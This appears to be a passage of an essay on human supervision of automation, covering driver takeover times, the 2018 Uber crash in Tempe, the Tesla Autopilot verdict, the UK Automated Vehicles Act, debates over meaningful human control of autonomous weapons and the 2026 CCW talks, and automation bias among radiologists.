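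In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested what happens to operators when automation fails. They gave people a car navigation task with five levels of computer help, from none to full automation. When the computer failed, people who had used full automation took longer to reach their next decision than people who had worked unaided. They had kept track of the basic facts about as well as the others, but they understood less of what those facts meant for the task. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had gone from actively working things out to passively receiving information. If so, a supervisor can be watching the road and still be slow to understand what she sees.

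Automation may also affect how much people feel that they are acting at all. In 2012, Bruno Berberian and colleagues studied this by asking participants to keep a simulated aircraft from colliding with others under four levels of automation. They used intentional binding, the tendency to judge that an effect follows an action sooner when the action is voluntary. As the level of automation rose, participants judged the gap between action and effect to be longer and reported feeling less in control.

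A weaker feeling of control doesn't prove that a person has less control. For example, the owner of a thermostat may not feel that they are controlling the heating, but they still choose the temperature. However, a supervisor has to be ready to act, and someone who feels that the machine is doing everything may be less inclined to check on it. Berberian's experiment did not measure whether this happens.

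### How long drivers take

Takeover time is the time from a warning or a critical event on the road to the driver's first intervention. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) covers 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. These yielded 520 average takeover times, one for each group of drivers under each set of conditions. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds.

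Many of the experiments compared two conditions directly, which allowed Zhang and colleagues to estimate how much difference each one made:

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device, compared with not holding one | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Doing a visual task hands-free, compared with no task | 0.29 seconds longer |
| Having a generous amount of time, compared with a short amount | 1.35 seconds longer |
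| Taking over for the second time, compared with the first | 1.00 second shorter |
| Getting a warning, compared with none | 0.58 seconds shorter |
| Warning by sound, compared with a visual warning alone (few studies) | 1.41 seconds shorter |

Another meta-analysis, *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time*, drew on 42 papers and sorted drivers' non-driving activities by whether they occupied the eyes, ears, hands or mind. The distinction matters because a driver listening to the radio, for example, can still see the road.

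The average takeover time of 2.72 seconds is shorter than the 3.4 seconds in the example of the lorry, but it is a poor guide to how much time a car should give its driver. Such averages reflect both how fast drivers can respond and how fast they choose to, and drivers who are given more time tend to use it. In one experiment with a 60-second countdown, they took over after 19.8 seconds on average, presumably because they saw no need to hurry. In urgent situations the averages were around 2.25 seconds.

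A safe limit also has to allow for slow drivers. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that individuals may take much longer than the mean, and that the drivers who crash are the outliers. They add that the meta-analysis measured how soon people took over, not how well they then drove. Earlier reviewers looked at how long drivers need to take over successfully and arrived at larger figures. One review concluded that anything under 7 seconds was too short for a fully distracted driver, and another that 10 seconds was adequate.

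Almost all the experiments took place in simulators, and only five studies used a real car. Participants in a simulator know they are in an experiment, and most probably expect something to happen during the session. A commuter on her two-hundredth uneventful trip has no such expectation, so real takeovers may well be slower. However, fear of dying could make drivers react faster in a real car than in a simulator.

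### Tempe, 18 March 2018

Just before ten at night, a Volvo under the control of Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was sitting in the driver's seat. Uber employed her to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

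| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 71 km/h | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
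| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |
| 0.7 after impact | Off | Brakes |

Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded the record of where Herzberg had been, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. Uber had also not programmed it to expect people to cross outside a marked crossing. Uber's engineers included the one-second pause deliberately because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, and they relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies. But the software did not alert the operator when the pause began.

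The car was coming out of a bend when its radar detected Herzberg, and drivers in a bend do not usually look beyond their own lane. The car reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, when she was 74 metres ahead. Full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it before it reached her. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see her and start responding, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

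Two seconds gives even an attentive supervisor little time to intervene. A person driving the car herself brakes as soon as she sees someone in the road, but a person supervising software also has to consider whether it is about to brake by itself. Uber expected its operators to intervene only if a collision was imminent, not simply because the software had misidentified something. An operator who waited one second to see whether the software braked would have used up half of the lower estimate of two seconds.

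Vasquez was not attentive. She looked down towards the console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. Records from a streaming service show that her phone was playing a television programme throughout the trip. Her lawyers later claimed that she had been looking at a messaging app for Uber's staff while the programme played, according to Fox News. Scripps News' *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty* reports that she told police Herzberg "came out of nowhere". A hazard would seem that sudden to anyone who looked up only one second before a collision.

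She missed the first step, but once she looked up she got through the last ones quickly, turning the wheel within about a second. That is faster than most of the averages Zhang and colleagues collected.

The investigators also found serious failures at Uber:

- It had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while the software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, and its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but an independent track test gave similar results.
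- It had moved from two operators per car to one about five months earlier. The remaining operator had to monitor the road and also note unusual events on a tablet.
- It had cameras pointing at its operators but seldom checked the recordings. In the eleven months to February 2018, it had identified 18 operators who broke the rule against using phones, so it knew that the problem existed.
- It had no safety division and no manager whose only job was safety.

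The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. It described the operator's long distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency", a decline in monitoring that worsens as a system becomes more reliable. That can only be part of the explanation, because the programme was already playing when the car reached the public road, before an uneventful drive that evening could have lulled her into starting it. But she had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and may have learned from those trips that little would happen.

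### The nearest human

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and Newsday (2023) reported that the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, and a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company in 2019. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on an Arizona law journal's website, questions whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation.

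The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this pattern. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although she had only limited control over what it did. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the company behind it. Elish's examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, after which much of the early criticism fell on the operators, who had been working with misleading instruments.

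A moral crumple zone is almost the reverse of the responsibility gap that worried Matthias and Sparrow. Elish worries that people will find somebody to blame, and that it will be whoever was closest to the machine.

The Tempe crash fits Elish's description only partly. Vasquez broke a rule she knew, and an attentive operator would probably have saved Herzberg's life, so she was not an innocent bystander. Yet Uber had given one person a task that people are known to do badly, removed her colleague, disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking, and rarely checked whether she was doing the task. The criminal courts punished only her. Vasquez is a moral crumple zone because of how the blame was divided, even though she deserved some of it.

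In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through a junction at about 100 km/h and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a Miami jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. Tesla's share of the compensation came to about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against the company, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

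Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. It argues that the driver, McGee, caused the crash through recklessness and that the car had no defect. At trial it stressed that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The victims' side replies that the jury heard enough evidence to find that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects contributed to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

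The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. According to Kang (2026), in *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*, a manufacturers' association objects that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving. The appeal was still open in November 2026, and Tesla was still urging the court to throw out the award, as Curley (2026) reports in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*.

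The two cases are only partly comparable, because one was a criminal prosecution and the other a civil claim, and Uber settled, so no jury weighed its share of the blame. But both drivers were looking at or for something other than the road while software steered, and the Miami jury still found the maker substantially at fault. If the verdict survives, a company that sells a supervised system will find it harder to answer every crash by saying that the driver should have been watching. If a court overturns all or part of the verdict, the effect will depend on the grounds, since a ruling that cut only the punitive damages would leave the division of blame unchanged.

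### Better alerts and better monitoring

Engineers can reasonably reply that the Tempe crash was an example of bad supervision, and that better alerts and closer monitoring of the driver would make supervision work.

Some of the evidence supports them. Mackworth found that observers kept up their performance much better when someone told them after each signal whether they had caught it. In Zhang and colleagues' data, a warning shortened takeover times, and so did a single previous takeover. About 19 minutes before the crash, even Vasquez took control three seconds after the software warned her that it was switching itself off.

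That alert worked because the software had detected that it could not continue. In the crash, the software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, and it then waited another second before alerting her. A system can only warn of trouble it has detected, so better alerts help least when it has detected nothing, which is when a human supervisor is most needed.

Sensor range also limits how early a car can warn its driver. The long-range radar on Uber's Volvo reached at most 180 metres, which a car travelling at 100 km/h covers in 6.5 seconds. At that speed, the radar could not provide a ten-second warning of a stationary obstacle. The car could give a ten-second warning before the end of a mapped route, because that location is known in advance.

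Driver monitoring helps when the system misses a hazard, because it keeps the person watching whether or not anything seems wrong. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car and installed cameras that alert the operator and notify a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. It also cut its top testing speed from 72 to 40 km/h, which gives everyone more time to react. The NTSB judged that the second operator and the monitoring only began to correct the failures of oversight.

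Ordinary drivers may learn to satisfy a monitor without paying more attention. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, reported on 14 people who each drove a Tesla for a month. They covered about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and set off 3,858 attention warnings. Warnings that escalated past the first reminder fell by 64 per cent after the first week. The Institute concluded that drivers had learned the timing of the reminders and responded just soon enough to stop them from escalating. That system mainly checked for hands on the wheel, and a camera that follows the eyes is harder to fool. But even a camera can't detect whether a driver understands what she sees, which is what people failed to do in Endsley and Kiris's experiment.

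Monitoring can probably make supervision safer than it was at Uber in 2018, and it is worth having for that reason alone. But its supporters tend to overlook that a driver who has to watch the road as closely as if she were steering still does the tiring part of driving, without the part that kept her alert. Supervision works best where the machine can brake or stop safely by itself if the person does nothing. The person is then a second line of defence, and the safety of everyone on the road does not depend on her completing four steps in three seconds.

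### From the driver's duty to the user in charge

Road law long assumed that someone would be driving. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Article 8 adds that drivers shall "at all times be able to control" their vehicles or guide their animals. Article 13 requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances and always be able to perform every manoeuvre required.

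This comes close to the ideal of direct control, but "able to control" describes a capacity, and the mention of animals shows that the treaty's drafters did not object to a second decision-maker as such. A horse sees the road and chooses where to put its feet, and a carter who can guide it satisfies Article 8. The drafters did assume that a person on the spot could take charge of any movement at any moment.

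Two amendments relaxed that assumption. The first, in force since March 2016, accepts systems that influence how a vehicle is driven if they meet United Nations technical rules or if the driver can override them or switch them off. A driver using lane-keeping assistance complies with the treaty because she can overrule it. The second, in force since July 2022, allows a country to do without direct human control. It treats the requirement for a driver as satisfied while an automated driving system is in use, provided that the system complies with the relevant technical rules and with the law of the country where it operates.

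Under the alternative adopted in the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car drives itself only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. A car that needs a watchful supervisor, as Uber's did, therefore does not count as self-driving. The Act also restricts marketing that could lead people to believe such a car drives itself, which is relevant to complaints like the one the victims made against Tesla.

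When an authorised self-driving feature is in use, the person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge". She can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives, and a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", is responsible for it instead. She must still be fit to drive and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. The government planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

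The takeover problem remains only when the car issues a "transition demand", which tells the user to take control within a set period. Her immunity ends when that period runs out. To reduce the danger, the Act requires the car to keep driving itself in the meantime, and to be able to cope safely if she fails to respond. The Act leaves the length of the period to the technical requirements for each vehicle. The period will have to be long enough for the slowest drivers as well as the average one.

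## A human decision for each attack

Road law increasingly allows a car to drive with nobody watching, but many people would never allow a weapon that much autonomy. Their strongest demand is that a person decide on every use of lethal force. This is less strict than the ideal of direct control, because nobody has to steer the missile after launching it. But it keeps the part of the ideal that seems most important in war, which is that a person chooses what to attack and gives that choice their attention.

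### Meaningful control over individual attacks

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate through Article 36, a British campaign group named after the provision of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions that obliges states to check whether new weapons are lawful. In early 2013 the British government assured Parliament that its weapons would always be under human control. That April, Article 36 replied that the promise needed explaining. An officer who switches on a machine in the morning and collects it in the evening still has some control over it. The group asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks.

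In a memorandum for diplomats later that year, Article 36 named three things that such control requires:

- Information: the people who plan and launch an attack need to know about the target area, the reason for proposing a particular target, and the likely effects of the weapon.
- Action: an attack should begin only when a human operator does something to start it.
- Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the result.

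Only the requirement of action is about who starts the attack, and an operator can meet it by pressing a button without knowing what is in the target area.

The term "individual attack" is less precise than it sounds, because the 1977 Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary without limiting how many shots, targets or hours one attack may include. An officer may make a single decision to fire one missile at one lorry or two hundred shells into a wood. A rule that a person must decide on each attack might therefore not require a decision on each target, and rarely requires one about each person who dies.

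### How long before the strike

The American lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell argued in *Banning Autonomous Killing* (2014) that law and ethics require people to make "near-time lethal decisions". She objected to weapons that kill according to a program written months or years earlier. The philosopher Peter Asaro similarly argued in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) that people cannot legitimately delegate the authority to start using lethal force to an automated process, because each killing deserves a person's attention. He compared the rules of war with the law applied in a courtroom, where someone has to interpret the rules for each case.

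The Dutch researcher Mark Roorda disagreed in *NATO's Targeting Process* (2015), arguing that planning and the choice of weapon can give people enough control even if nobody decides anything in the last few minutes. Long before a weapon fires, military staff set objectives, study possible targets, estimate the harm to civilians and choose a weapon. If that weapon will select its final target by itself, the staff must judge beforehand whether it will do so lawfully in the conditions they expect, and use something else if they can't be confident that it will.

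The two sides would judge Israel's Harpy differently. This drone circles over an area and dives at any enemy radar that starts transmitting. An officer chooses the area and the launch time, but the strike may come hours later, when the radar's crew switch it on. On Roorda's view the officer may well have controlled the attack, while on O'Connell's she decided too early to have controlled it.

Suppose that the officer sees no civilians near the radar when she launches the drone, and that civilian vehicles pass the site at random, once every four hours on average. The chance that none has passed after *t* hours is

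*P* = e^(−*t*/4)

If a vehicle passes a site every four hours on average, the chance that none has passed is 98 per cent after five minutes but only 47 per cent after three hours. At a remote site where a vehicle passes once a month, the chance is still above 99 per cent after three hours. The value of making the decision shortly before an attack therefore depends on how quickly the facts can change. Limits on where and for how long a weapon operates can provide some of the same protection.

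The type of target matters for the same reason. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), recommends restricting autonomous weapons to things that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. These stay military however they are being used, but a civilian bus that carries troops is a lawful target only while it is used that way, and may be full of ordinary passengers by the time a drone arrives.

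Surrender is harder to plan for. The soldiers in Sparrow's example had laid down their weapons before the aircraft bombed them, and no officer could have known in advance that they would. O'Connell's position is much stronger where people may surrender or be wounded than it is for an attack on an isolated radar.

### Sharkey's levels of supervision

The British roboticist Noel Sharkey, a founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, replaced the choice between "human" and "autonomous" control with five levels:

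| Level | What the person does | Sharkey's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Acceptable, under the conditions below |
| 2 | Chooses from a list of targets that a program provides | Acceptable if the person deliberates as fully as at level 1 |
| 3 | Approves a target that a program has selected | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Has a limited time to veto an attack on a target that a program has selected | Unacceptable |
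| 5 | Nothing: the program selects the target and starts the attack | Unacceptable |

Sharkey's conditions for the first level are demanding. The person must know the situation in the target area at the time of the attack and be able to notice changes. She must take an active part in the decision and have time to consider whether the target is necessary and appropriate and what else the attack might damage. She must also be able to call off the attack quickly.

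Having a human in the loop usually means that a person approves a single target proposed by a computer. Sharkey rejects this arrangement because people tend to accept what a computer recommends, which psychologists call automation bias. Choosing from a list is only subtly different, since an operator could work down the list just as thoughtlessly. The value of both methods depends on whether the operator has looked into the target herself, which a diagram of who presses which button doesn't show.

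Much conventional warfare would fail Sharkey's test too. A gunner firing at map coordinates that a patrol radioed in half an hour ago doesn't know the situation at the target and can't stop the shell once it's fired. Sharkey's test therefore describes good targeting better than it distinguishes autonomous weapons from other weapons.

### Being killed without a decision

Some opponents of autonomous weapons would object even to a machine that chose its targets as accurately as a careful soldier. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations investigator on unlawful killings, argued in a 2013 report that machines lack morality and mortality and so should not have the power of life and death over people. On this view, a person who kills should at least recognise that the victim is a human being and take the decision seriously. A machine can only match sensor readings to a profile, and treating someone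 this way violates her dignity.

One reply is that people have long killed one another without such recognition. An artillery crew may never know who was in the building they hit. A landmine explodes under whoever steps on it, perhaps years after a soldier laid it. If dignity requires a decision about each victim, these weapons violate it too. Amanda Sharkey concluded in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2019) that autonomous weapons can offend against dignity in several ways, but that other weapons do so as well. She advised opponents of autonomous weapons not to rely on dignity alone.

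Mines are a better example than artillery of killing without a human decision. Someone who shells a building chooses the target and the day, even if she doesn't know who is inside, but nobody chooses when a mine explodes or whom it kills. A supporter of the dignity argument can say that mines are wrong for that reason, and many states have banned anti-personnel mines, though chiefly because of the civilians they maim. The ICRC wants a similar ban on autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", in wording that closely follows the 1997 mine ban treaty. The comparison with mines is therefore a problem only for those who object to autonomous weapons but accept mines.

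A human decision can be just as degrading, which is a harder problem for the dignity argument. Slugger O'Toole's blog post *Why a treaty on ‘killer robots’ would not stop ‘human safaris’* (2026) recounts how a Russian drone chased Yuriy, a 52-year-old street trader, through a market in the Ukrainian city of Kherson on 4 August. He held a handful of garlic up to the camera to show the operator that he sold vegetables. The operator detonated the drone anyway, putting Yuriy in hospital with concussion and shrapnel wounds. A UN commission had concluded in May 2025 that Russian drone attacks on civilians in the area amounted to murder as a crime against humanity.

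This operator had full direct and conscious control. He picked Yuriy as his victim, steered the drone and watched him plead. He probably understood the garlic, but he showed no mercy. A machine could not have shown mercy, because it would not have understood the garlic. The human decision did nothing to protect Yuriy, though it gives a court someone to try, if it can ever arrest him.

### One minute at a Patriot battery

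Well-meaning people can also decide on an attack without controlling it. The Patriot is an American air defence system that can fire automatically or be fired by its crew. *Effective, Deployable, Accountable* (2021), from E-International Relations, lists it among older systems that can engage targets without further human involvement, and calls such systems relatively uncontroversial because they mostly target incoming missiles. Patriots shot down two allied aircraft in the first weeks of the 2003 Iraq war.

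On 23 March a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning to base and killed its crew, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. According to the British Ministry of Defence's accident report, published the following year, the battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and showed it heading straight for them. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer, got no reply, and fired.

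People made the decision to attack, but the machine's mistake determined the result. The crew had little else to go on. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of the few that Iraq might have had. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace. Their training had taught them to recognise typical threats but paid too little attention to false alarms. The investigators thought that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the software to reclassify it. But the crew believed a missile was coming at them, so waiting would have seemed suicidal.

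On 2 April another Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 over Iraq and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, writes that the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, and that an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready as a precaution, without realising that in automatic mode they would then fire. A human order started the attack, but the officer had not decided to attack.

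The Defense Science Board, which advises the US military, reported in 2005 that Patriot operations had been largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control. That would have helped in the case of the F/A-18, where no one clearly decided to fire. The crew that shot down the Tornado did decide to fire, and a data link to another radar would probably have helped them more than additional control over firing.

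### Twenty seconds for each name

Lavender, a piece of Israeli military software, is a decision-support system rather than an autonomous weapon, because it helps people choose targets but doesn't attack them. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported on its use in Gaza for *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew news site Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. According to them, Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants, and at its peak it had marked as many as 37,000. Officers approved names from its output, and other people planned and carried out the strikes, often on the targets' homes.

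One of the officers said he spent 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. Kenneth Roth, the former head of Human Rights Watch, quotes him in *AI weapons systems are already here* as saying he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". According to Abraham's report, the main check was that the target was a man. The officers also said the army had examined a sample of several hundred names and found Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time.

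The Israeli army denied this account, saying it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition and the army's own rules.

If the officers are right, one person working eight hours a day could have gone through all 37,000 names in about 26 days. An error rate of 10 per cent across the whole list would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked, and a check that the target is male would catch only the women among them. If the army is right, its analysts examined the grounds for each target, as Article 36 asked. Outsiders can't easily settle which account is true. But in both accounts a person approved every target, so a 20-second rubber stamp and a proper investigation would both satisfy a rule that required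 only human approval.

A stricter rule could require a minimum time for each review or a second source of evidence. This would make it harder for officers to approve targets without examining them, but a commander who wants many targets quickly will press officers to do only what the wording of any such rule requires. The Lavender reports are as much about this demand for targets as about software.

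### Control, judgement and command

The United States has long preferred a different standard. Its Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for the talks in Geneva, the American delegation explained that no single level of judgement suits every situation. It pointed out that an operator who approved each recommended strike by reflex might control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise hardly any judgement.

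The officers' account of Lavender supports the delegation on that point, and so does the fact that the Patriot crew had a minute before they fired on the Tornado. The American standard is weak because the word "appropriate" lets the government that wants to use a weapon decide how much human judgement to require. The directive requires senior officials to review some autonomous weapons before the military develops and fields them, but it sets no minimum level of judgement for every attack.

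Nathan Wood, a philosopher who works on the ethics of war, argued in 2025 that some readings of meaningful human control amount to a ban on autonomous weapons. The strictest reading requires a person to choose each target shortly before the strike, so no weapon that picks its own targets after launch can satisfy it. People who want a ban can accept this result, but they then have to argue for the ban openly, because a government may endorse "meaningful human control" while meaning something much weaker.

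A 2026 proposal would replace the term "human control" with "human command". The word has some advantages. A commander who sends out a patrol doesn't choose where each soldier aims, but she sets the mission and its limits and can be guilty of what she ordered. This resembles the overall control that Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio describe, and fits Roorda's account of decisions made well before the shot.

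But command over soldiers works partly because soldiers understand orders and can refuse them. Roth recalls that President Hosni Mubarak of Egypt fell from power once his army made clear that it would not fire on protesters. A weapon cannot refuse an order on moral grounds, so someone who commands machines loses a check that she may not want but that others depend on. The word "command" therefore describes the commander's duties well but is misleading about the machines under her.

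The political theorist Elke Schwarz argues that these systems leave no room for meaningful control, however governments define it. In *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2018), she describes three limits. Operators who work through a computer interface tend to defer to it. They cannot examine the vast amounts of data behind a recommendation. And the machine works too fast for them to think, although speed is one of the main reasons for using it. The operator becomes a component of the system, and adapts to its pace and its way of sorting the world into targets.

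Schwarz's objection explains why adding a person to a fast system so often fails. It applies best to Lavender, as the officers describe it, and to air defence. It is less convincing for a slow weapon with a narrow task, such as a naval mine that its owners switch on remotely and that reacts only to the sound of one class of warship. Its users can study its data and take days to decide. If Schwarz is right about the faster systems, the remedy is either to do without them or to have people decide much earlier, when they have time.

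### Geneva, September 2026

Diplomats have discussed these questions for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2025 the chair of its group of governmental experts used his first two questions to delegates to ask whether direct control is necessary, as Human Rights Watch (2025) noted in its reply. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, he suggested as an alternative that people might in some situations exercise judgement and control more indirectly, for instance before the system selects a target.

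In the surviving remarks from one afternoon of the group's final session in 2026, most speakers gave some version of the second answer. *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic United Nations transcript, shows that Singapore opposed a suggestion that people should be able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore's delegate said this would contradict the notion of autonomy, and that nobody could intervene meaningfully in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Canada thought control could be direct or indirect, depending on the context. Bangladesh accepted indirect control but warned that human involvement must not become "merely remote or procedural".

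The ICRC, whose views on the laws of war carry particular weight, told the session that this law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. Controlling the effects means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them. A gunner, for example, has no control over a shell in flight but usually has a good idea of what it will hit and how far the blast will reach. A Harpy's owner can also limit its effects, by keeping it to an area with no other radars. The ICRC's test allows for both weapons, but it applies to each attack separately.

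Delegates also argued over word order. Earlier drafts, such as the CCW group's *Rolling Text* of 18 December 2025, had used "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The chair suggested "control and human judgment" instead. Israel welcomed the change because the old phrase could lead readers to think of ongoing human control over the machine. The United Kingdom agreed, and said human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a weapon needs. Greece preferred the old wording but could accept the new. In the new phrase, "human" describes only the judgement, so a geographical limit built into the software can count as control.

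The group adopted its report by consensus, officially on 4 September but in fact early on the 5th. A few days later, the chair presented it to the states and said it included a requirement of control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict. According to the United Nations transcript of that meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he added that the report specifies how people exercise this control and judgement, and that it requires an understanding of how a weapon's effects may vary with circumstances.

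None of this requires a person to decide on every target. The report characterises autonomous weapons by what they are capable of and sets conditions for using them. According to a United Nations transcript of the last hours before adoption, the chair explained that a weapon fits the report's description of an autonomous one if the people planning an attack specify only a category of target and the system determines which objects in it to attack. If the planners pick out a particular enemy formation, they have determined the group of targets themselves. An autonomous weapon may still be lawful. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text does not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use.

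Campaigners were both relieved and disappointed. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomed the text's affirmation that complying with the law requires human control and judgement. But it said that Russia, the United States and others had weakened the text, which no longer referred to ethical considerations or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States had sought flexibility on human judgement in particular, even though the text was not binding.

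Those deletions matter more than the order of the words. An officer can't anticipate the effects of an unpredictable weapon, so a text that asks for judgement about effects depends on weapons being predictable. The remaining requirement to understand a weapon's effects may partly ensure that predictability if governments read it strictly.

### A mandate without a treaty

The CCW's Review Conference took up the issue next, in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Before it opened, Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other states proposed starting negotiations on rules. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year, and in October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a resolution calling for negotiations. But the CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree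 to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome, an agreement to hold more talks, to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

Early on 21 November the conference gave the expert group a new mandate for 2027 and 2028 to continue developing an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The ICRC regretted the outcome as a missed opportunity.

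The governments disagree about whether new law is necessary. Russia holds that existing law already covers these weapons and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. Austria fears that differing national approaches would undermine the law. Anews reports that the experts are to recommend in 2028 whether the instrument should become a binding protocol, and any member state will be able to refuse.

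## Approving the output of decision software and AI agents

Civilian organisations also rely on human approval. Software recommends that a bank refuse a loan, or an AI agent proposes to delete a file, and nothing happens until someone approves it. The approver is in the loop, but this gives her control only if she would have turned down a bad proposal.

### Accepting a wrong answer

Noel Sharkey objected to letting operators merely approve a weapon's targets because of automation bias, which can lead people to accept a machine's output even when the available evidence shows it is wrong. For example, a pharmacist might dispense an adult dose because the software suggested it, although the chart says the patient is six years old. The same bias might lead her to overlook a dangerous drug combination because no alert came up.

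In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with the help of suggestions. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. The suggestions were correct for the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
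|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. The software in the experiment was wrong 30 per cent of the time, which no hospital would knowingly accept, so the results can't be used to estimate how often automation bias harms patients. They do show that a specialist may fail to correct a bad suggestion even with the image in front of her.

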